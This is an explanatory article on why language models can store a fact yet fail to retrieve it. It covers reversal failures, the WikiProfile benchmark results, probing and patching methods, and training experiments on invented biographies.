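# Facts a language model has stored but cannot retrieve when asked in certain ways

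## How a language model stores a fact and how a question reaches it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns many facts, such as who wrote a book, where a company has its headquarters, or what a politician's native language is. But the model may give a fact correctly when asked one way and fail to give the same fact when asked another way.

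Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the rock band Oasis in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* A model asked where Oasis played its first gig may well give the right answer, the Boardwalk club, but the same model may fail when asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" This is called a reversal failure. Both questions depend on the same fact, and the first answer is good evidence that the model has stored it. But a test that only counts right and wrong answers would score the second reply as if the model had never learned the fact. Similar failures occur when a question is worded or formatted differently, or when it needs the fact only as one step towards something else.

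### Tokens, weights and training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the research into factual recall uses GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual name is split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into Piet, ro, Men and nea.

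From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, so that for three tokens

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂).

The model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Training on the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" therefore makes "Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis", but it doesn't train the model to predict "Oasis" after "Boardwalk".

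The model computes these probabilities from the tokens so far using numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 1.5 billion of them. The weights are set during pre-training, the long first phase of training. At each position in the training text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. A fact gets into the weights because it helps to predict text, not because anyone enters it. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) point out in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that this procedure does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

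Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pre-trained weights and uses a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts web text into one that answers questions, and researchers also use it to add new facts to a finished model. Roberts and colleagues worked with T5, a Google model pre-trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which they illustrate with a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 with pieces blanked out. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers with no accompanying article, so the answer to "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" could only come from the weights.

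They named this task closed-book question answering, after the exam in which students rely on what they have memorised. An open-book system may search the web or receive a document along with the question, so a right answer about the Boardwalk would be no evidence that the model has stored anything about it. In the closed-book task, the model receives only the question and has to answer it from its weights.

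### What counts as a fact

Researchers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, use (Dante, born-in, Florence), and the Oasis fact becomes (Oasis, played its first gig at, the Boardwalk club). Work on the inside of the network often calls the object the attribute. To test for a triple, Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template for each relation, filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". They found that some templates drew out more facts than others, and concluded that a single template gives only a lower bound on what a model has learned, since another wording may succeed where the first fails.

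Calderon and colleagues take their facts from Wikipedia pages, where the relation between two entities is often too complex to express in one word. They therefore treat a fact as a whole proposition about an ordered pair of entities. The subject is the entity that comes first in the source text and the object is the one that comes later, regardless of the sentence's grammar or the importance of the two entities. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject.

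Reversing a fact can produce a question with several correct answers. "Where was Dante born?" has one answer, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many, and a model that names someone else born there is also correct. To measure reversal failure, researchers therefore have to choose facts that have a single answer in both directions, or add detail to the reverse question until only one answer fits. (The word "famous" in the Boardwalk question helps narrow the answers.) Calderon and colleagues checked each question using a language model with web search and discarded a fact if any of its questions had several answers.

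### Layers, hidden states and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes its input in a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes the computation as a grid, with the tokens along one side, the layers along the other, and one hidden state in each cell. The model computes its prediction for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

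Each layer computes two updates to a state and adds both to it. One comes from attention, which moves information between positions using several units, called heads, that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights only to the current token and earlier ones, then brings over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The other update comes from a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Several research groups regard the MLP as a kind of lookup table. When the incoming state matches a pattern in its first set of weights, the second set adds a corresponding vector to the state.

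The model splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le", so under the backward-only rule the state at "le" is the first that can draw on the whole name. In the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", that state cannot contain anything about the words "is in the city of", because they come later. If the network looks up facts about the Space Needle at that point, it does so without any information about which fact will complete the sentence.

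### The usual account of recall

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) describe what they call a canonical picture of how a model gets from a question to the stored answer. Several groups have built up this picture since 2022. Geva and colleagues state it most clearly, dividing recall into three steps. Their example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

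In the first step, the early and middle layers gather information about the subject at its last token, here "Music". They gather much more than the question requires, as would be expected if the question has not yet reached that token. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised version for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". At the token "Jordan", the network first combines the two names into a representation of one person, and the MLP then adds what its weights associate with that person, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. In the second step, attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt. In the third, attention heads in later layers use that information to select the matching attribute from the subject's state and copy it to the last position, where it becomes the prediction.

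Later work has qualified this account. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), some heads hardly use the subject. They respond to the relation and raise the probability of a whole class of answers, such as all owners or all cities, and the model reaches the right answer because several such contributions add up in its favour. Researchers also disagree about where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues placed them in the MLPs of the middle layers. Geva and colleagues gave a larger role to the earlier MLPs and argued that the attention heads hold some associations in their own weights. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) attributes recall in Alibaba's Qwen models more to attention in the earliest layers than to the MLPs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and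 Goldberg (2026) call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They argue that one fact involves several layers, which need not be adjacent, and that the network often has more than one route to it.

All of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, GPT-J has 6 billion, and the LLaMA and Qwen models in the studies of 2025 and 2026 have between 1 and 8 billion. Researchers can download these models and look inside them. The companies behind the strongest commercial systems do not release the weights, so outsiders can only question those systems and record the answers. Larger transformers plausibly recall facts in roughly the same way, but this is an assumption.

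On this rough account, lookup runs in one direction. The name in the question acts as the key, and the network retrieves what training has attached to that key. A network that retrieves the Boardwalk when given "Oasis" may not retrieve Oasis when given "Boardwalk". A two-hop question, which needs two facts in sequence, is harder because the network has to look up the first fact, then start a second lookup from a name that isn't in the question, all before it writes the first token of its answer.

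### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states without changing the model's weights. They run many sentences through the model, collect the hidden states (or some component, such as the output of the attention heads) at a chosen position, and label each sentence with a property, such as which relation it expresses. The classifier learns to predict the label from these states. It is usually linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the values in them for each possible label, so it cannot do much reasoning of its own. If it predicts the labels of new sentences well, the states contain that information in a readable form. This does not show that the model uses the information, and Popovič and Färber caution that analyzing their probes explains the probe's decision, not the computation inside the model.

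The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes the model's final step, which converts the last layer's state into probabilities over the vocabulary, and applies it to a state from a middle layer. One can then list the most probable tokens or follow a single token from layer to layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow a single token in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* to find the layer at which the unstated middle item of a two-hop question emerges. The reading is an approximation, and Geva and colleagues warn that it is least reliable in the early layers. A middle layer may hold information in a form that the output step does not translate into the expected word.

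Patching replaces one hidden state with another and measures how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues do this in three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its value from the clean run. They measure that state's effect by how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with the noise.

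Hochman and colleagues patch in states from a different sentence. A model completing "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" receives, at some layers, the states it computed for Bill Gates. If it still answers "German", it did not need those layers. Geva and colleagues use a related technique, attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two positions over a range of layers to show where information has to pass. Unlike a probe, patching can establish that a state matters for the answer. But it can also mislead, and Hochman and colleagues admit that some of the alternative routes they found may be ones the model never takes in an ordinary run.

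### Thinking on and off

Many recent models write text, usually called thinking, before they give their final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to work through the problem step by step. Developers train newer models further so that they write their thinking by default. In both cases, the model produces the thinking by ordinary next-token prediction. Each token it writes becomes part of the text on which the next prediction depends, so attention can use a name that appears in the thinking just as if the question had contained it. In a closed-book setting, the model receives no new information from outside while it writes.

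Calderon and colleagues tested the same models with and without thinking. They switched thinking off in GPT-5 and in Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 by setting the amount of effort or the token budget to zero. They used a chain-of-thought prompt to switch it on in GPT-4.1 and the open Gemma 3 models, which do not think by default. The weights are the same in both conditions, so if a model names Oasis with thinking on and fails with it off, the difference cannot lie in what training stored. With thinking on, the model may have retrieved the stored fact, or it may have worked out or correctly guessed the answer from other things it had stored.

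## Stored and retrievable: two definitions and how to test them

A model that answers the direct question about Oasis correctly but fails the reverse one has learned the fact in one sense but not in another. Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model has stored it and "known" if the model can retrieve it. Anyone can test a model, even a closed commercial one, against these definitions by asking it questions and marking its answers.

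The distinction helps developers choose a fix. If a model never stored a fact, it probably needs more training text or more weights. If it stored the fact but fails to give it, more copies of the same text may add little, and the developer has to improve how the model retrieves what it has stored.

### The two definitions

Both definitions rest on a grade for a single question. A model picks its tokens with some randomness, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly a minute later. Calderon and colleagues therefore collect eight answers to each question. A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each one with the correct answer. The grade is

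g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Refusals and answers at the wrong level of detail count as neither right nor wrong. For example, "the Black Panther Party" is at the wrong level of detail when the right answer is Fredrick Allen Hampton, one of its leaders. A model passes a question if g(q) is greater than 0.5, so it fails with four right answers and four wrong ones.

A model has stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, both of which use a context like the one where the fact probably appeared in its training data. In both, Calderon and colleagues give the model the opening of a Wikipedia page, cut off just before the object of the fact. In the first test, the model continues the text. In the second, a direct question about the fact replaces the unfinished last sentence. They added the second test because developers train most current models to answer users, and such a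 model may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact. They turn thinking off in both tests to limit the model's ability to infer the answer.

A fact is retrievable if the model passes all four of a set of ordinary questions, which come without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse. One of each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other is phrased as a user might ask it. If E is the set of two storage questions and R the set of four ordinary ones, then

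stored: g(q) > 0.5 for some q in E

retrievable: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in R.

The researchers put the four ordinary questions to each model twice, with thinking off and with thinking on.

Passing a storage question is good evidence that the weights hold the fact. Failing both storage questions is weaker evidence that they don't, because the model might have answered correctly if given a different passage. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their storage questions may miss some stored facts.

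### One fact worked through

One fact in their data is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The subject of the fact is Love and Money, and the object is Paterson. The passage gives the band's home city, the year it formed and the names of the other three musicians, then stops after the word "bassist". The counts below are invented.

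| Question | Thinking off: correct / incorrect | Grade | Thinking on: correct / incorrect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 3 / 4 (one vague answer) | 0.43 | not used | |
| Passage, then a question about the bassist | 6 / 2 | 0.75 | not used | |
| Direct, close to Wikipedia's wording | 7 / 1 | 0.88 | 8 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 5 / 2 (one refusal) | 0.71 | 7 / 1 | 0.88 |
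| Reverse, close to Wikipedia's wording | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 6 / 2 | 0.75 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 3 / 5 | 0.38 | 5 / 3 | 0.63 |

The model fails to continue the passage correctly but passes the question that follows it, so it has stored the fact. With thinking off, it names Paterson when asked about the band but usually fails to name the band when asked about Paterson, so the fact is not retrievable without thinking. With thinking on, the model passes all four questions.

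Calderon and colleagues call this profile "recall with thinking", one of five profiles they define. If the model had passed all four questions with thinking off, the profile would be direct recall. If it had given one more wrong answer in the last row with thinking on, the grade there would be 0.5 and the fact would count as a recall failure, meaning that the model has stored it but cannot reliably give it even with thinking. In a storage failure, which they call an encoding failure, the model fails both tests, with and without thinking. In the fifth profile, inference without encoding, the model fails the storage test but answers correctly with thinking, perhaps by reasoning or by a good guess. For each model, fewer than 0.5% of facts fit none of the five profiles, because the model passes the four ordinary questions without thinking yet fails both storage questions. The researchers attribute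 these cases to chance or grading errors.

### The WikiProfile benchmark

To apply the definitions on a large scale, the researchers built a benchmark, WikiProfile, with ten questions for each of 2,150 facts: the six in the table and multiple-choice versions of the four ordinary ones. They tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google and graded about 4.5 million answers.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the construction. They gave it the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had it pick out entities that a reader could not guess but that were the only correct continuation of the preceding text. As an example of what to avoid, the instructions give a sentence placing the airline Airlink in Johannesburg, South Africa, because a reader who had never heard of the airline could still supply the country. The researchers kept 5,000 candidates and had the model write the questions.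 About 2,200 facts passed the checks, which included a web search for other possible answers.

The researchers then checked by hand 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as badly made. They also compared the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a second grader built on GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. This is reassuring because Google's models wrote the questions, graded the answers and were among the models tested.

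### What the models stored and retrieved

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts in the benchmark. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Stored | Stored and retrievable without thinking | Stored and retrievable only with thinking | Stored but not retrievable even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
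| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. With thinking off, they could not reliably retrieve 26–34% of all the facts despite having stored them. With thinking on, this fell to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 had stored more than 70% of the facts it failed to retrieve even with thinking.

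These percentages may not hold for the newer models OpenAI and Google have since released. Later models are not necessarily better, since GPT-5.2 stored and retrieved fewer facts than GPT-5. There is some evidence that newer models still have the problem. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether models can retrieve facts when a question lacks the explicit words that usually prompt retrieval. It reports that accuracy on little-known entities dropped by more than 20% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

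Across the four Gemma 3 models, storage failures fall from 85% of facts in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Over the same range, the share of facts that the model has stored but cannot give without thinking rises from about 13% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily get better at retrieving what it has stored.

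Their own figures show that the 1B model can directly retrieve only about 6% of the facts it has stored. This share rises to 24% at 4B, 37% at 12B and 47% at 27B. Larger Gemma models therefore do retrieve better, and the number of recall failures grows with model size because small models have so few stored facts to fail on.

A fact's popularity affects retrieval more than storage. Calderon and colleagues ranked the facts by visits to their Wikipedia pages and compared the least popular fifth with the most popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it could retrieve 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of about 21 points. The retrieval gap was much larger than the storage gap in 10 of the 13 models, and the exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models.

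Earlier researchers usually attributed poor results on rare facts to limited capacity, reasoning that a model has no room for facts that seldom appear in its training data. Given the new figures, this cannot be the whole explanation for the strongest models. But when storage rates are so close to 100%, they can hardly differ much between rare and common facts. If a model has stored a rare fact only weakly, the passage may be enough to bring it out when a bare question is not. The storage test would then hide a real difference in how well the model had learned the two groups.

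### Whether retrieval is the bottleneck

Calderon and colleagues conclude that retrieval is now the main obstacle for the strongest models. Part of the gap they measure between stored and retrievable facts comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as retrievable only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage, and that each result was independent of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²) and all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). It would appear to have a serious retrieval problem even though every question was equally hard for it. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one wording will usually pass the other, so the actual effect is smaller, but it still widens the gap.

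The researchers chose this contrast because, they argue, one success in a suitable context is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, whereas a model that really knows the fact should give it whatever the wording or direction of the question. They repeated the analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, and their main conclusions held, with recall failures making up a larger share of errors at the stricter thresholds. But this check does little to answer the objection, since at a stricter threshold it will normally still be harder to pass four questions out of four than one out of two.

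Dropping the reverse questions gives a better check. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it has stored, compared with about 65% when it also has to pass the reverse questions. Roughly half of the 35% failure rate therefore comes from counting reverse questions, while rewording makes no significant difference in these data. The remaining failures are still substantial, since GPT-5 does not reliably give about 17% of stored facts even when asked in the direction of the original text.

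Another problem with the storage test is that its passage, which is about 100 words long, may give a model enough information to infer an answer it has not stored as such. For example, a passage about a Glasgow band and its other members narrows down who the bassist could be. Calderon and colleagues answer that they selected facts that are hard to guess and kept thinking off. Gemma 3 1B also received the same passages and still failed on 85% of the facts, so the passages do not simply give the answers away.

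But a large model has much more background knowledge to combine with the passage, and it can still combine facts within its layers when written thinking is switched off. One could estimate how often this happens by running the storage test on facts too recent to be in the model's training text. If a model still completed many of those passages correctly, the 95–98% figure would be too high.

Wikipedia is also a favourable source. The researchers chose it partly because developers are likely to include it in their training text, and they wanted facts that even small models might have stored. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to other text. In a summary published in August 2026, Calderon and colleagues are less careful and write that the strongest models "encode nearly all facts".

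*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this broader claim. It estimates the size of closed models from the number of obscure facts they can give, such as the founding years of institutions. This number keeps growing with the number of weights across three orders of magnitude, and newer models do not give detectably more of these facts than older models of the same size. Some of the growth may come from better retrieval, because the estimate is based on the models' answers. But large models evidently still have not learned many facts outside the better-known parts of Wikipedia, and a bigger model may still be the right remedy for those.

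"Stored" may not describe a single property. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as capital cities and the instruments that musicians play, as models learned them during training. Facts that a model learned on one task often did not carry over to another. It also found separate sets of weights that held the same fact for different tasks. If this is common, a model that completes a Wikipedia passage may have stored the fact for completing text but not for answering questions. Its failure on the question would then be a narrower kind of storage failure, and the remedy would be to train it on more tasks, since a better question would not help.

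### Better prompts and more samples

Besides restoring the original context, researchers can look for facts that an ordinary question misses by trying many wordings, which is an older method. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this with BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. They added to the sentence templates of Petroni and colleagues by collecting new ones from Wikipedia sentences and by translating existing ones into German and back. With the original templates, the smaller BERT model answered correctly for 31.1% of facts. A weighted combination of templates raised this to 39.6%, and counting a fact whenever any one template succeeds gives 52.6%.

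That last figure probably includes many lucky guesses. The researchers allowed up to 40 templates of each type for a relation, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score 22.0%. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for WikiProfile, because it gives a model only two chances to show that it has stored a fact and requires mostly correct answers in one of them.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, kept the question fixed and looked at many possible answers. They measure knowledge of a fact by whether the right answers score higher than the wrong ones. Every right answer forms a pair with every wrong one, and the measure is

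K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

The result depends on the scoring method. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, either when producing an answer or when judging a proposed answer to be true. An internal score may also use the hidden states. To build one, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 2,000 other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the probe ranks answers better than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

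One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an older Google model, gave BMW by far the highest probability. There were two right candidate answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities for producing the answers ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

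The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers took 1,000 random samples from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the right answer by hand if it had not come up. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama 3.

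In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share is 7.2% under a stricter count, which also requires the model to have given the right answer a probability below 1%. Repeated sampling therefore misses some facts that the hidden states seem to distinguish. It also improved accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% for the models' most straightforward answers to 23.7% for the answers the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples. When the researchers added the missing right answers to the samples, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 32.0% of the time.

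The probe shows that a model's states respond differently to a right answer when the model is given one. This is closer to recognition than to retrieval, and a linear probe may learn some general signs of a plausible answer along with the fact itself. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using wrong answers that the model itself had proposed, since obviously wrong answers could inflate the score. They lacked the resources to repeat the procedure on larger models, and a single error in marking answers right or wrong can make a perfect ranking look imperfect, or the reverse.

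Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out much of this hidden knowledge without access to the model's states. Thinking may provide such a context. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question and found that models with thinking on reached correct answers that they almost never produced with it off.

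## Which training text makes a fact retrievable

A model may be unable to retrieve a stored fact because of how the fact appeared in its training text. This is hard to investigate in commercial models because their developers do not publish that text. Correct answers are also hard to interpret, since a model that names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from a copy of the same question with its answer.

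Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models could memorise a biography word for word and still fail on nearly every question about the person. They could answer the questions once the training text gave each person's facts in several wordings and orders, a practice known as augmentation.

### Invented biographies

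Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100,000 people a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer, and the city of the employer's headquarters. They drew the first five independently at random, so a person's university doesn't help predict the employer. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography of six sentences, one per attribute, in the same order for everyone. One biography is about Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Each sentence follows one of about 50 templates for its attribute, and only the first sentence contains her name. Meta's Llama model wrote the biographies for a second, more natural version.

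The researchers also wrote six questions about each person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and accepted only exact answers. They trained every model on the biographies of all 100,000 people but on questions and answers for only half of them. The score is the percentage of questions about the other half, the held-out people, that a model answers correctly. The model never trained on questions about these people, so it has to get the answers from their biographies.

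The experiment compared two orders of training. In the first, the usual practice, the model trains on the biographies and is then fine-tuned on the questions. In the second, it trains on a mix of biographies and questions from the start.

### One wording or five

In the first regime, with one biography per person, a model with 124 million weights went through the biographies about 540 times and learned to predict their attributes with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it scored 9.7% on the held-out people. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always follow the name directly and which the model gave correctly 33% of the time. It got most of the other questions wrong.

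A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes over the text, did no better, regardless of the fine-tuning settings. Forgetting does not explain the failure either, since accuracy rose only slightly when the researchers froze the pre-trained weights and trained a small number of additional ones.

By the definitions in the previous section, these models have stored the facts. Given Anya's biography up to "She had a professional role at", such a model continues with "Meta Platforms", but it cannot answer a question about which company she worked for.

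Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

| Biographies in pre-training | Right answers about held-out people (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One per person, each in its own random order | 4.4 |
| Five per person, same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five per person, different wordings, same order | 41 |
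| Five per person, different wordings, random order | 96.6 |

Translating biographies into French also helped, raising accuracy to about 40%. A single random order lowered accuracy, probably because the birth date no longer always follows the name. The number of training steps did not change, so a person with five biographies appeared about as often in training as a person with one. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra repetition.

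### Why it matters that the fact is stored on the name

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in a biography the trained model's hidden states contain each attribute. They looked at six positions, each just before one of the attributes, such as the word "on" in "was born on". At each position they trained a linear classifier to predict all six attributes from the last layer's hidden state. They kept the network's weights frozen, apart from a small adjustment to the vectors for the input tokens.

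At the first position, the model has received nothing about Anya except her name and the words "was born on". If the classifier can already predict Meta there, the model has connected Meta with her name.

For the model that trained on one biography per person, the classifier got the employer right only about 2% of the time at the first position. It did no better after the birth date, the birth city or the university, but its accuracy was almost 100% at the word directly before the employer. For the model that trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes from the first position on.

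The difference follows from next-token prediction. Training makes "Meta" more probable after all the preceding text in the biography, including Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. If these always come in the same order, the model can use the whole combination as the key to the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to the flawed inference that someone with this birthday who went to MIT must work for Meta. The combined key predicts the employer correctly every time in training, so training doesn't push the model toward a simpler one. But a question contains only the name, which is a small part of the key.

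With five shuffled biographies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name and sometimes after the university or the birth date. Only the name reliably comes before it, so the model learns to retrieve the employer from the name.

This fits the usual account of recall. If the hidden state at "Forger" doesn't contain Meta, the attention heads in later layers cannot copy it from there. Fine-tuning on questions about other people can teach the model which attribute to look for, but it doesn't add Anya's employer to the state at her name.

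A second probe tests this more directly. The model receives only a person's full name, and a classifier tries to predict the person's six attributes from the model's final state. Across the different versions of the biographies, the probe's accuracy closely matched the accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. This correlation is stronger evidence than one found in an existing model because the researchers varied the training text themselves.

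Partial shuffling solves only part of the problem. In one version of the data, sentence order varied except that the birth date always came before the birth city. The classifier predicted the birth city much better after the date had appeared, so the model had partly tied the city to the date.

A model that reads in both directions can have the same difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. In "Bellevue, WA", the easiest clue to the city is the state next to it, so the model learned to connect the city with the state rather than strongly connecting it with the person's name.

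### People with many biographies help people with one

Nobody can reword every fact in a web-sized body of text, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when only some people have several biographies. They kept one biography, with its sentences in random order, for each of their original 100,000 people, and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They pre-trained a model on both groups and fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only.

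Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with the biographies that Llama wrote. The text about these people had not changed, and the model had seen no questions about them. The probes showed that their attributes were now more directly attached to their names. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to use names as keys, and applied this to everyone.

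The effect depends on how similar the two groups' texts are. It was weaker when the celebrities' sentences were shuffled and the other group's sentences kept a fixed order. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' text with text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but the model still struggled to answer questions about the biographies.

### The phases of fact learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the biographies to track learning step by step. They wrote a new biography each time a person came up in training, then tested the model on sentence templates it had never seen for that person. A good score therefore means the model had learned more than a fixed wording, but they measured only how well it completed sentences and did not ask it questions during training.

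Their yardstick is a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. Its average error, or loss, is the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of people with the value v. With 300 equally common universities, for example, such a model gives each one a probability of 1/300, and its loss is log 300, or about 5.7. A lower loss means that it has learned something about particular people.

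Zucchet and colleagues found that the model learns in three phases. It first learns how common each answer is, which lowers its loss to H. The loss then stays at H for a long period that grows almost in proportion to the number of people. The model learns which attributes belong to whom only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns it needs for recall. When it predicts the wrong university, training corrects the weights along the paths that attention used. If attention went mainly to words like "received their education in", little of the correction reaches the name. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

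This partly explains why celebrities help. When some people appear often, the model gets through the plateau sooner, and the attention it develops also works for other people. The researchers made the i-th most common person appear in proportion to 1/i^α and varied α. At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and at α = 0.7 the hundredth person appears about one twenty-fifth as often as the first. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. But the model learns rare people slowly, so the best mixture depends on how long training lasts. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally gave better results.

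They also suspect that celebrities have a smaller effect when nobody's biography is repeated. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on the same text about each ordinary person hundreds of times, which makes the wording particularly easy to memorise.

Snapshots of larger models during pre-training show some of the same pattern. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) examined OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-weight model, and found that the correct name was among its ten most probable answers fairly early but took longer to rank first. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pre-training, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that inserted invented facts into pre-training. Each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, and the gain faded unless the fact came up again.

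### Questions before or among the documents

Allen-Zhu and Li's second regime, which mixes questions into pre-training, worked much better than fine-tuning on questions later. With only one biography per person, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about held-out people, or 77.7% when Llama wrote the biographies. Augmentation raised these scores only a little.

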